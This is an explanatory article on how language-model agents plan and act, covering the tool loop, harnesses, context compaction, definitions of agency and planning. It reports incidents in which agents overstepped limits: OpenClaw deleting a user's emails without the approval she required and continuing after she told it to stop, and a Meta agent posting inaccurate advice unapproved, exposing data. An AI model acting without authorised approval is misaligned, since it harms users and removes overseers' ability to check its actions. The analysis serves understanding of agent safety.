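# Agentic behaviour in language models: how they plan and act, and why harm does not require intent

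## How a language model is made to act

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text, and usually trained further to follow instructions and complete tasks. On its own it only produces text, so if it writes a list of commands, a person has to run them. Developers turn the model into an agent by connecting it to ordinary software that carries out the commands in its output, adds the results to the text and runs the model again. *Agentic Large Language Models, a Survey* (Plaat, van Duijn and colleagues, 2025) similarly distinguishes models, which predict, from agents, which reason, act and interact.

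Programmers let agents edit code on their computers, and private users have connected them to their email. Agents can do damage in these roles, and people disagree about whether it then makes sense to ask what the agent intended. Much of that disagreement depends on how the system works, in particular which part produces an action and which part carries it out.

### From predicted text to completed tasks

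The network works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words stored as integers. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Software draws one token from that distribution, appends it to the sequence and runs the network again, so a page of text takes hundreds of runs. During pretraining, the first phase, developers run an enormous amount of text through the network and adjust its weights, the numbers inside it, to make the text's actual next token more probable. That text includes manuals, error logs and forum threads in which somebody repairs a server, and a network that predicts it well has learned a lot about how such repairs go. But a pretrained model is not yet much help to anyone. Given a question, it may well continue with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web.

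In instruction training, developers collect requests together with good replies and continue training the model on those pairs, so that a useful reply becomes the likely continuation of a request. The model still produces only text. It can produce "I have deleted the file" as easily as any other sentence, but the sentence is true only if some other program deleted the file.

In reinforcement learning, the model produces an output, a person or a program gives it a score called the reward, and training changes the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Nobody has to write out the ideal reply. The score may come from people's preferences between answers or from an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests. Researchers call automatic scores verifiable rewards. Agents depend heavily on this kind of training because hardly anyone could write down the ideal sequence of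 two hundred commands for a software repair, but a test of the result is often easy to write.

All of this happens before anyone uses the model, and the weights ordinarily stay fixed during use. A few examples in a prompt can change what the model does next, which researchers call in-context learning, but Plaat and colleagues point out that this does not change the weights. Anything an agent learns while working therefore has to be kept in the text it is working from or in a file it can open.

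### Context, tool calls and the harness

The context is everything the model can read when it produces its next output, including instructions, past steps and results. Anthropic's guide *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines it as the set of tokens included when sampling from the model. Every model has a context window, which is the maximum number of tokens for one call, counting both input and output.

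A user's request is usually a small part of the context. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes what OpenAI's coding agent Codex sends to the model at the start of a conversation. The request comes after descriptions of the available tools, a message stating which folders the agent may write to and when it should ask for permission, any standing instructions from the user, and the name of the current folder. Each message has a role (system, developer, user or assistant, from highest to lowest priority) that indicates how much weight its content should have.

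A tool is a function outside the model that it can ask to have run, such as a search, a shell command or a payment. The model does so with a tool call, structured text that names the tool and gives its arguments. A call to check the free space on a disk might look like this:

```
{"name": "shell", "arguments": {"command": "df -h"}}
```

A model's request to use a tool has no effect unless a program carries it out. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, "The model never runs anything on its own." The developer's application extracts the arguments, performs the operation and sends the output back with the next request. For a few tools, such as web search, a separate program on Anthropic's servers does this instead. The model receives only a description of each tool and its results, not the code behind it. If a tool is described as "archive" but its code deletes files, the model cannot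 know this unless a result shows the deletion.

The harness is the software that runs the tool calls, returns the results and decides when to stop. It also contains many of the restraints. Codex confines its own shell tool to a sandbox, an environment with limited access to files and the network. The sandbox doesn't cover tools that a user connects from other servers, and Bolin notes that these have to enforce their own guardrails. Two tool calls with similar text can therefore be subject to quite different controls.

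The model only writes text, and the harness acts on it. This separation is less reassuring than it seems, because a harness that runs without approval prompts executes a call as soon as the model finishes writing it, before any person has read it.

### The loop of action and observation

In its simplest form the harness is a short program:

```
h = goal + tool descriptions + first observation
repeat:
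    a = model(h)                  # the model produces text
    if a contains no tool call:
        return a                  # final message, the run ends
    o = execute(a)                # the harness runs the tool
    h = h + a + o                 # both go into the history
    if the step limit is reached:
        stop
```

Researchers write the same thing in symbols borrowed from reinforcement learning. Let g be the goal, o_t the observation at step t (what the environment returns, such as a file listing or an error message) and a_t the action. The history h_t holds the goal and everything that has happened so far:

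```
h_t      =  (g, o_1, a_1, o_2, ..., a_(t-1), o_t)
a_t      ~  π(·|h_t)
h_(t+1)  =  (h_t, a_t, o_(t+1))
```

π is the policy, meaning the model treated as a rule that gives each possible action a probability, given the history. The symbol ~ means that the software samples the action from those probabilities, so the same history can lead to different actions on different runs. The environment then returns o_(t+1), and the cycle starts again with a longer history.

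An action is itself a string of tokens. *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) spells this out: the model draws each token a_t^i given the history and the tokens of the action so far, which makes the probability of the whole action a product,

```
π(a_t|h_t)  =  π(a_t^1|h_t) · π(a_t^2|h_t, a_t^1) · ...
```

and the environment executes the command only once it is complete. Choosing an action is next-token prediction carried on until a command is finished. No separate organ of decision comes into it.

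The formalism also includes the true state of the environment, s_t, which the agent never sees in full. In the guide's example from a text adventure, the agent goes south and reads that it is in front of a garden, but the garden may contain much that this description leaves out. Such a setting is called a partially observable Markov decision process. Ordinary computer work fits this model fairly well, since a folder listing shows the names, sizes and dates of files but not who needs them.

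### What serves as memory, and what gets lost

Because the model's weights stay fixed while it works, the history serves as its memory. *Slipstream* (2026) calls the context the agent's working state, which records observations, constraints, partial progress and unresolved subgoals. Codex resends the conversation so far with every request, rather than keeping a running session on OpenAI's side. Each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one so that the server can reuse earlier computation.

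An agent's history grows quickly. In *Context engineering*, Isabella He (2026) had an agent compare eight review documents on animals used in ageing research, each about 41,000 tokens long. The context grew from 1,058 tokens on the first turn to 335,279 on the fifth. File contents made up 96.3% of it, and the task instructions 0.1%. A model with a window of 200,000 tokens would have stopped after three turns. A larger window allows more turns but leads to what engineers call context rot, where the model recalls any one token less reliably as the window holds more of them.

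The usual remedy is compaction, in which a model summarises the history and the harness replaces the history with the summary. In *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026), this happens when the history reaches a set fraction of the context limit, and later responses depend on the summary instead of the original history. Anything the summary leaves out can no longer influence an action unless the agent comes across it again. According to *Slipstream*, harnesses now trigger compaction well before the window is full, as a routine part of long runs.

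When He switched compaction on, a summary of 2,783 tokens replaced the earlier conversation. It contained all three main facts she looked for and none of three obscure ones from the appendix tables. One would expect this pattern from a summary, but the check was rough. It covered a single run and searched the summary for strings such as "18" and "60", which could appear by chance.

Losing an instruction is worse than losing an appendix figure, because the agent can find the figure by opening the document again. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) reports that on average about one of three rules was missing after the first compaction and about two after the tenth. In real coding sessions, compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what not to do six times as often as specifications of what to build. Those instructions often existed only in the conversation.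 *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a result from ConPACT, the test set introduced in *Lost in Context Compaction*, in which compactors kept only 17% of user constraints on average. These figures differ too much for either to be treated as a general rate, but both show that compaction loses instructions. The six-to-one ratio is probably the more important finding, because it means that a compacted agent tends to keep its task but lose the limits on it.

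Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, described such a loss in February 2026. She had told OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to suggest which emails in her inbox to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she approved. The agent started deleting emails without her approval. According to Yue, whom Simon Willison quoted on his weblog, the inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and "it lost my original instruction". This is her own explanation, but it matches the pattern in the tests.

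Harness designers can reduce the damage in several ways. *RECAP* (2026) keeps the original task prompt and the latest action and observation word for word, and summarises only what lies between. This protects the original request, but the summary may still drop a limit that the user adds halfway through. A harness can also replace old tool results with a placeholder and leave all other text unchanged. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports that this solved as many software problems as summarising did, at lower cost, and infers that rewriting the text contributes more to the loss of constraints than shortening it does. Extracting the constraints in a separate pass and pinning them in the context preserved most of them.

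Notes in a file give a model memory outside its context. Anthropic describes a Claude model playing *Pokémon* that kept tallies over thousands of game steps and read its own notes after each context reset. Notes can also lose information. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* uses the term "authority collapse" for cases where a memory system, when tidying its entries, keeps a claim but drops the conditions its source attached. For example, "The folder can go once accounts has signed off" becomes "the folder can go". This happened in 48 of 49 tested combinations of memory system and model. Labelling each entry with the authority behind it eliminated the unauthorised actions that followed.

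### What ends a run

A run normally ends when the model produces a message without a tool call. In Codex, that message may be a report or a question, and it returns control to the user. The basic loop doesn't check whether the goal has been met. If the model writes that the backup will now fit, the run ends whether or not that is true.

The loop can also end for reasons less related to the task. The output may reach its length limit, the model may refuse, or the next request may exceed the context window, in which case the server rejects it. Many harnesses also cap the number of steps. He's loop allows twelve turns, and Anthropic's server-side loop pauses at its limit, after which the application can resume it.

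A person can also step in, but whether the agent stops depends on how they do it. Yue sent several messages telling the agent to stop, and it kept issuing commands. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* reports that she ran to the computer and killed the processes. Commenters later told her that the word "stop" on its own is hard-coded into OpenClaw as a command. A harness that intercepts a stop word ends the loop, whereas a sentence such as "don't do anything" is at best added to the history as more text, which makes further tool calls less likely but doesn't rule them out.

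### Where the pattern came from

Before 2022, researchers mostly treated reasoning and acting as separate topics. Some prompted models to write out a chain of thought, which is reasoning text that precedes the answer. Others had models output actions for a browser, a game or a robot. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) combined the two in one stream by enlarging the set of actions A to A ∪ L, where L is the space of all language. An action from A goes to the environment, which returns an observation. An action from L, called a thought, only adds text to the context that later actions depend on. It doesn't affect the environment and returns no observation.

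ReAct tested the idea on PaLM-540B, a Google model, without changing its weights. The prompt contained one to six worked examples, in which a person had written thoughts alongside actions. Two of the tests were about facts. In HotpotQA, the model answers questions that need more than one Wikipedia passage, and in Fever, it judges whether a claim is true. For both, the model could search Wikipedia, look up a string on a page, or finish with an answer. The other two tests were ALFWorld, a text game in which the player finds and uses objects in a simulated house, and WebShop, a mock online shop with 1.18 million products.

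| Test | Reasoning only | Acting only | ReAct | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, exact match (%) | 29.4 | 25.7 | 27.4 | 67.5, best supervised system |
| Fever, accuracy (%) | 56.3 | 58.9 | 60.9 | 89.5, best supervised system |
| ALFWorld, success (%), best prompt | – | 45 | 71 | 37, imitation-trained agent |
| WebShop, success (%) | – | 30.1 | 40.0 | 59.6, human experts |

On HotpotQA, ReAct did slightly worse than reasoning alone. To find out why, Yao and colleagues read 200 trajectories (a trajectory is the full record of one run). Invented facts accounted for 56% of the failures with reasoning alone and none of those with ReAct. Reasoning errors, which included repeating the same thought and action over and over, made up 47% of ReAct's failures, compared with 16% for reasoning alone. Another 23% of ReAct's failures followed from searches that returned nothing useful.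 The prompting method with the best HotpotQA score, 35.1, ran ReAct first. If ReAct returned no answer within seven steps, the method took the majority answer from 21 reasoning-only attempts.

The gains were much larger in the game and the shop. The 71% on ALFWorld came from the best of six prompts. The average was 57%, and even the worst prompt, at 48%, beat the best acting-only result. The comparison agent had trained on 100,000 expert trajectories for each type of task. A variant whose thoughts only restated the environment and the remaining goal reached 53%, which suggests that the freer reasoning also helped.

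*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputes that explanation. It reports that performance depended little on interleaving thoughts with actions, or on what the thoughts contained. Performance depended instead on how closely the worked examples resembled the task, and even swapping in synonyms in the examples could disrupt it. This could partly explain the original ALFWorld result, where the examples came from the same type of task as the test. But whatever the reason the prompt worked, an agent still needs observations to learn which drawer is empty.

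Yao and colleagues warned about connecting models to action spaces, and limited their own experiments to Wikipedia and a shop where the model could not make real purchases.

### How current systems differ

Current agents still use this loop, but they can learn it through further training instead of relying on a few examples in the prompt. *ReAct* provided some early evidence of this. With two smaller versions of PaLM, prompting for thoughts and actions gave the worst result of four methods on HotpotQA. After further training on 3,000 successful trajectories, the same approach gave the best result, and the smallest model outperformed a model nearly eight times its size that was prompted with any of the four methods.

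Developers have since moved to reinforcement learning over whole trajectories. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) draws the contrast with the older practice, in which training amounts to a decision problem one step long: the model gets a prompt, gives an answer and receives a score. In *AgentGym-RL* (2025) the agent acts for N turns, and only then does the environment return a single reward r(τ) between 0 and 1 for the trajectory τ. Training looks for weights θ that make the expected reward as high as possible:

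```
maximise over θ:   E[ r(τ) ],   with τ produced by π_θ in the environment
```

*Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that early actions now affect the final result. A dull first step, such as checking how much space is left, can become more likely because runs that begin with it tend to succeed. But a single score at the end doesn't show which steps contributed to it, so a needless or careless step in a successful run can become more likely along with the useful ones. Some training schemes give a reward r_t at each turn and maximise the sum of γ^t · r_t, where a factor γ below 1 makes later rewards count for less. Rewarding each turn provides more guidance, but it also means someone has to get more scores right.

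Anthropic states that it has trained Claude on thousands of successful trajectories that use its standard tools for running shell commands and editing files. It says Claude calls these tools more reliably, and recovers from errors better, than it would with custom tools that do the same job. *RECAP* includes compaction in the training, so the model practises writing its own handoff summaries and working from them.

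Models still reason between tool calls, as in *ReAct*, but they are now trained to do so. *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (2026) describes a model that first produces reasoning, then an action that depends on it, and then receives the next observation. Codex adds the reasoning, the tool call and the tool's output to the input for the next step. The full reasoning is encrypted and accompanied by a readable summary, so a user who reads the log afterwards sees the summary.

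### A disk that is nearly full

As an example of the loop, suppose a small firm has a server with a 100 GB disk, and a backup runs every night. An administrator gives an agent a shell tool, a way to send messages, and the goal g: "Free enough space for tonight's backup to run." The first observation, o_1, is the name of the current folder.

| t | Action a_t | Observation o_(t+1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Check disk usage | 100 GB in total, 96 GB used, 4 GB free |
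| 2 | Read the backup settings | Needs 20 GB free; starts at 02:00 |
| 3 | List the largest folders | Databases and applications 55 GB, "old_exports" 30 GB, logs 6 GB, caches 5 GB |
| 4 | Delete the logs | 10 GB free |
| 5 | Clear the caches | 15 GB free |
| 6 | Inspect "old_exports" | Last changed 14 months ago; files belong to a shared account; no note on what they are for |

Once the backup settings are in the history, a current model would probably write that 20 GB is needed and 4 GB is free, so it has to find another 16 GB. From the folder sizes, it could work out that logs and caches together would free only 11 GB. Writing this reasoning doesn't change anything on the disk, but it stays in the history and affects what the model does next.

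At step 7 the disk is still 5 GB short. Deleting "old_exports" would leave 45 GB free. Messaging the administrator would free no space until somebody answers, and the backup starts at 02:00. The agent has seen the folder's size, its age and an account name in the listing, but whether anyone still needs the files is part of the state it has not observed. Both continuations have some probability under π(·|h_7), and the harness will execute whichever tool call the model generates.

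## What separates an agent from a content generator

Suppose the administrator with the full disk had pasted the folder listing into a chat window and asked what to delete. The model might have suggested "old_exports", and the folder would have stayed on the disk until the administrator removed it. Here the model is a content generator, because its output has no effect until a person uses it. When the same model is connected to a shell tool, almost the same output can delete the folder.

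Some established definitions of an agent include both a language model with shell access and the same model in a chat window, and one of the best known also includes a thermostat. Most people would call only the model with shell access an agent.

### What the definitions include and exclude

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (1995) gives the broadest definition in wide use, which covers any system we can regard as using sensors to perceive its surroundings and effectors to act on them. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) lists this alongside six later definitions from computer science. The textbook definition excludes very little. Even a chatbot is an agent if receiving a user's message counts as perceiving and replying counts as acting. The textbook is stricter when it separates agents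 from mere programs. As *Validity Is What You Need* (Benthall and Clark, 2025) summarises it, agents operate under autonomous control, perceive their environment, persist for a long time, adapt to change and take on goals.

Stan Franklin and Art Graesser (1997) defined an autonomous agent as a system that is part of an environment, senses it and acts on it over time in pursuit of its own agenda, and thereby affects what it will sense later. That last condition excludes a program whose output never comes back to it as input. A thermostat meets the condition, because it heats a room and then measures the warmer air. Franklin and Graesser counted the thermostat as an agent and put it at the low end of a range of agents, with humans and some animals at the high end.

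Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings (1995) proposed a weak and a stronger notion of agency. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (Bent, 2025) lists the parts of the weak notion as autonomy, interaction with other agents, timely response to the environment, and initiative in pursuing goals. An ordinary thermostat does not meet the weak notion, because it neither communicates with other agents nor takes initiative. The stronger notion adds knowledge, belief, intention and obligation, so people have argued for at least thirty years over whether an agent needs something like a mind.

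Alan Chan and colleagues (2023), who had newer systems in view, list four properties of agentic systems: underspecification (the system can reach a goal without precise instructions on how), directness of impact (its actions affect the world with little or no human mediation), goal-directedness (it acts as if pursuing an objective) and long-term planning. Directness of impact most clearly excludes a content generator. Casper, Bailey and colleagues (2025) used these properties to decide which systems to list in *The AI Agent Index*, a public database of deployed systems. They point out that chatbots often cause harm when a user acts on the output, whereas an agentic system can cause it directly, for instance by hacking a website.

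The index listed 67 systems at the end of 2024. It left out any that were not meaningfully more agentic than ChatGPT-4o, which could already search the web. It also left out ReAct, on the grounds that nobody could use it competitively off the shelf. A system missing from the index may therefore still be an agent.

Anthropic distinguishes agents from workflows by what determines the order of the steps. In a workflow, the developer's code fixes the path in advance and the model supplies content, whereas in an agent, the model directs its own process and tool use. A system that always summarises a complaint, classifies it and drafts a reply is a workflow, however good the drafts are. If the model decides whether to look up the order, ask a colleague or issue a refund, the system is an agent. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) quotes Anthropic's definition alongside OpenAI's, which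 is "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". A workflow that runs unattended could meet OpenAI's definition.

### The complaint that the word has lost its meaning

Bent argues that, with so many definitions in use, readers can no longer tell from the word "agent" what kind of system a paper describes. She compares two papers from one AI conference, both with "agents" in their titles. One connects several language models in a hierarchy to make medical decisions, and the other trains agents by reinforcement learning to play games such as hide and seek. A test designed for either system would reveal little about the other. Wooldridge and Jennings had already warned that "agent" might become a "noise term".

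Lassiter and Bent still find no accepted definition of an agent in 2026, and they think the confusion hurts users. They cite a study of what its researchers call "prompt gambling", in which people hesitated to give an agent an instruction because they couldn't tell how far it would go. Benthall and Clark object that companies describe several linked model calls as a "multi-agent system" when the arrangement may amount to dividing a program into subroutines. They also argue that a chatbot trained to win users' approval is already an agent in the classic sense, because it maximises something.

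These complaints are largely fair, and they are a good reason not to infer much from a product's label. But they don't rule out a real difference between agents and content generators. Bent herself keeps the word "agent" and sets minimum requirements for it: a measurable and lasting effect on the environment, pursuit of a goal through several steps, and an up-to-date representation of the environment. A basic chatbot doesn't meet these requirements. Anyone worried about a particular system can also ignore the label and examine how the system's parts are connected.

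### A working distinction

Each stage of the action loop suggests something to check:

- **Choice.** Does the model choose the next step, or does a person or prewritten code?
- **Effect.** Does the choice take effect without a person?
- **Feedback.** Does the result feed the next choice?

A system is an agent acting on its own if it meets three conditions. It chooses its own steps, which is how Anthropic distinguishes agents from workflows. It affects the world without a person intervening, which Chan and colleagues call directness of impact. Its actions also affect what it senses later, which is the last condition in Franklin and Graesser's definition. These conditions apply to the whole system, including its harness and permissions, so the same model can be a content generator in one product and an agent in another.

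The list leaves out long-term planning because a chatbot can write a forty-step plan without carrying it out, and an agent can act without a long plan, for example by deleting a file. It also leaves out learning. *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Wissuchek and Zschech, 2025) includes adaptability among its conditions, following a definition by Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders in which an agent learns from past interactions. Read strictly, this condition would exclude most current agents, since a model's weights normally stay fixed during use, but a loose reading would admit any chatbot that responds to a correction.

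Wissuchek and Zschech give GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, as an example of an agentic system because it watches the programmer's work and generates or modifies code. Under the working distinction, Copilot produces content when it suggests code for the programmer to accept, and it acts when it edits the code by itself.

The feedback condition assumes that something carries over from one choice to the next. Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, argue that too little carries over in language-model agents for them to count as normal agents. They cite the underlying model's lack of memory between calls, its random sampling, its sensitivity to small changes in wording and its reliance on text for everything it perceives. To speak of one agent over time, an observer must be able to distinguish it from its surroundings and recognise it later, with reasonably consistent aims. A stored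 history helps, but Perrier and Bennett hold that any persistence then depends on how somebody selects and summarises the text, and is not a property of the model.

The compaction tests support this objection, since a summary can keep an agent's task and lose the limits on it. But the objection concerns how far to rely on an agent and doesn't settle whether the agent acts. To clear a disk, the system needs only enough continuity to carry the amount of free space from one step to the next, and the history provides that. The objection is a reason not to expect a stable character, since an agent that respected a limit on Monday may not respect it on Tuesday, when its context is different.

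### Hard cases

| System | Choice by the model | Effect without a person | Feedback into the next choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | No, the user decides what to do | No | Only if the user reports back |
| Chatbot with search | Yes, if it decides when to search | Yes, the search runs | Yes |
| Fixed pipeline that emails model output | No, the code decides | Yes | No |
| One-shot code that runs automatically | Yes, once | Yes | No |
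| Thermostat | No, it follows a fixed rule | Yes | Yes |
| Coding agent that asks before each command | Yes | No | Yes |

A chatbot that decides to search, reads the results and searches again is an agent, though a very limited one because it mostly reads. If ordinary software runs a single search on every question before calling the model, the model did not choose to search, so the system is still a content generator.

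The email pipeline is neither an agent nor a content generator. It sends the model's output to people without anyone checking it, but the model doesn't decide whether to send it and receives no information about the result. The pipeline could still send a false payment demand to ten thousand customers, so a system that isn't an agent can do serious damage when its output takes effect without human review.

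One-shot code is more contentious. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) grade systems by how much of the program the model controls, and illustrate each level with a line or two of code. At the lowest level, the software only prints the model's output. Further up, the model picks between two branches, then selects a function and its arguments, then decides whether a loop should continue. At the top, the model writes new code and the machine runs it. Their example for the top level contains no loop, so a script that runs once would outrank an agent that works through hundreds of steps with a fixed set of tools.

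The disagreement arises because Mitchell and colleagues measure how much control people give up, while the working distinction depends on whether a system adjusts its actions to the results it sees. They have a sound reason to rank writing new code high, since that code can do anything the machine permits. But under the working distinction, a model that only writes a script is not an agent, even if the script contains its own checks, because the model wrote them before it had seen any results. Once the harness returns the error message and lets the model try again, the system is an agent.

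The thermostat has effect and feedback, so whether it is an agent depends on what counts as choosing. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) quotes Russell and Norvig's view that an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's prior knowledge instead of its own percepts and learning. A thermostat relies on its designer for everything except the current temperature. A language model also depends heavily on what its developers put into it, but nobody wrote a rule connecting a 14-month-old folder with a delete command. The two differ in degree, and Franklin and Graesser's single range is a reasonable way to show this.

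The coding agent that asks before acting is the most common of these cases and the hardest to classify. The model decides what to propose, and the person decides whether it happens. It makes sense to call this a supervised agent, because changing a setting is enough to remove the supervision. Supervision can also weaken without any change of setting, since someone who has approved forty harmless commands may not read the next one. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) warns of "meaningless rubber stamping" by users who have stopped paying attention.

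### Degrees of agency

Because of cases like these, several researchers grade systems on a scale instead of sorting them into two groups. Feng and colleagues use five levels of autonomy, named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An operator directs the work and asks the agent for help. An observer can only read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch. The model, tools and task can be the same at every level, so developers choose how autonomous an agent is and can make it more capable without making it more autonomous. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses these levels to sort a company's own agents by risk.

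Feng and colleagues also separate autonomy from agency, by which they mean the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. They use "intention" loosely for whatever prompts an action. An agent that can only use a calculator has little agency, but it has a lot of autonomy if it runs all day in the background. An agent with many tools that keeps asking for feedback has more agency and less autonomy. The distinction matters for safety because removing tools limits an agent's agency, while making it ask more often limits its autonomy, and neither change addresses the other risk.

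Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade AI systems from 0 to 5 on four dimensions: autonomy, efficacy (how much the system can change, and in what kind of environment), goal complexity and generality. They compare a Waymo self-driving car with two older systems, ChatGPT-3.5 without tools and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-3.5, chat only | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
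| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The car is more autonomous than either language model but less general, which a single scale could not show. But the scores are the researchers' own judgements, and the two language-model systems differ in both model and tools, so the table doesn't show how much the tools contributed. The chatbot scores 2 for efficacy, even though it only writes text, because it operates in what Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call a mediated environment, where a system affects the world only through people who interpret its output and act on it.

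The same level can mean different things on different autonomy scales. The scale in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) runs from L0, which is like hard-coding a task, to L5, which is full autonomy. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) places its own test agents at L2 on that scale because they send email and run shell commands unaided but don't reliably recognise when a task is beyond them, an ability L3 requires. On Feng and colleagues' scale, L2 means that the user and agent plan and work together. Readers therefore can't tell what a company means by "an L2 agent" unless it names the scale.

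### The advice on Meta's forum

In March 2026 The Information reported an incident at Meta that falls on the boundary between an agent and a content generator. A software engineer used an in-house agent, similar to OpenClaw, to analyse a technical question that a colleague had posted on an internal forum. The agent then posted its answer on the forum without the engineer's approval. The colleague followed the advice, which Futurism reports was partly inaccurate. For almost two hours, engineers could access company and user data they were not authorised to see. Meta rated the incident Sev 1, the second-highest level on its scale, although Privacy Guides' *Severe Meta Cybersecurity Incident Caused by AI Agent* (2026) reports that an employee said other security issues contributed to the severity.

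Meta confirmed the incident and said that no user data was mishandled. Its spokesperson disputed the agent's role: "The agent took no action aside from providing a response to a question" (The Verge, quoted in Futurism). The spokesperson added that the employee knew from a disclaimer that the answer came from a bot, and that the engineer who acted on it would have prevented the exposure by doing other checks.

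The system was generating content when it wrote the analysis, and Meta's description would be accurate if the analysis had gone only to the engineer who asked for it. But posting it on the forum before the engineer had approved it was an action. The colleague then took the step that exposed the data. In Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's terms, the agent acted directly on the forum and reached the data only through a mediated environment.

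Meta is right that the agent changed no access settings, but the phrase "no action aside from" understates the importance of publishing the answer, which bypassed one of the two people who might have caught the mistake. It is unknown whether the engineer would have caught it. People also pass on bad advice from chatbots, so the incident is weak evidence that agents cause more harm than content generators. It is better evidence that an ordinary act such as posting a reply can bypass a human check. The Information called the agent "rogue" in its headline, but the same sequence could happen simply because a forum tool had no approval prompt.

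### Acting and being responsible

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, would object to the claim that the model chose anything. He thinks moral responsibility requires an agent that can take its actions as its own and answer for them. Someone who injures another person during an epileptic seizure has caused harm, but the movement expressed no commitment and we don't blame them. Commitments, he argues, require states that mean something to the agent itself. A thermometer's reading is about the temperature only for the people who read it, and a wrong reading is a malfunction rather than a mistake by the thermometer. Keshet thinks the outputs of language models are like the thermometer's readings, and that drawing tokens at random varies the outputs without making the model their author.

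In the working distinction, "choose" means only that several next steps were possible and the model's output, rather than a person or prewritten code, determined which one occurred. This is compatible with all of Keshet's conclusions about blame. His seizure example shows why choice in this sense still matters, since the injury is real even though nobody is to blame for it. The distinction doesn't depend on whether language models could have commitments, which is a question about intent. Mitchell and colleagues also doubt that AI agents have genuine agency, but argue that risks to people grow with the control that people hand over.

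*AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (2026) makes the more sweeping objection that AI systems have no meaningful agency, because people set their purposes from outside and their behaviour results primarily from design decisions, including any built-in randomness. The administrator set the goal of freeing disk space, and developers built the model, but none of them decided that the logs should go before the caches, or what should happen to "old_exports" with the disk still 5 GB short. Design decisions may determine who is responsible for the outcome but be little help in predicting it.

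The two sides are closer on who is responsible than their dispute over the word suggests. Keshet leaves responsibility with designers, deployers, users and institutions. In the Meta case, that could include whoever allowed the tool to post without approval, the engineer who ran it, and the colleague who followed its advice. In its statement, Meta faults only the colleague.

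## Planning and breaking a task into parts

By step 3, the agent with the full disk could already predict that deleting the logs and caches would not free enough space. Some agents write out a whole sequence of steps before they start, and others decide each step when they reach it. Researchers disagree about how well language models plan, partly because "plan" can mean an exact solution that a program can check or just a list of things to do next.

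### What a plan is

In classical planning, a branch of AI much older than language models, a task consists of an initial state, a set of actions and a goal. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before it can happen, and effects, which are the facts it adds and removes. If a state s is a set of facts and G is the set of facts that make up the goal, then:

```
action a can happen in state s if    pre(a) ⊆ s
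the next state is                    s' = (s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a)
a_1, ..., a_n is a valid plan if     each action can happen in its turn, and G ⊆ s_n
```

Suppose there are three blocks. C stands on A, and A and B stand on the table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. A block can move only if nothing is on top of it, and only to the table or to another block with nothing on top.

| Step | Action | Why it can happen | State afterwards |
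|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Move C to the table | Nothing is on C | A, B and C all on the table |
| 2 | Move B onto C | Nothing is on B or C | B on C; A on the table |
| 3 | Move A onto B | Nothing is on A or B | A on B, B on C |

Breaking a task into parts can go wrong even when each part is easy. AI researchers call one small example the Sussman anomaly. Block C starts on top of block A, block B is on the table, and the goal is to get A on B and B on C. Whichever part is done first has to be undone to do the other. If A goes onto B first, it has to come off again, because B can't move with A on top of it. If B goes onto C first, C is still on A, so both have to come off before A can move.

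A classical planner is a program that searches for a sequence of actions that achieves a goal. The standard ones are sound, meaning that every plan they return is valid, and many are complete, meaning that they will find a plan if one exists, given enough time and memory. Somebody first has to describe the task in a formal language, usually the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). *SafeGen-LLM* (2026) notes that experts have to build this description by hand, that small changes in the environment can break it, and that the search often becomes very slow as the task grows.

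A language model can plan from an ordinary sentence such as the administrator's request, and it produces the plan the same way it produces any other text. Nothing in that process checks preconditions, so the model can write "put A on B" while C is still on top of A. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) point out in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* that planning with a language model is neither sound nor complete.

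### Writing a plan and revising it

The simplest way to make an agent plan is to have the model write a plan before its first action. This takes perhaps a few hundred tokens, but the model writes the plan when it has the least information about the task. In the disk example, the plan might be to delete the logs, clear the caches and confirm that the backup will fit. The folder sizes at step 3 show that this cannot work. But the old plan stays in the context, which makes the agent more likely to keep following it.

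An agent that reasons again after each observation, as in ReAct, can drop a plan that no longer fits, but each revision requires another run of the model over a longer history. The agent can also lose direction and start repeating itself, as ReAct agents sometimes did. Many tasks suit a rough plan at the start combined with a fresh decision at each step.

### Searching, and splitting a task only when needed

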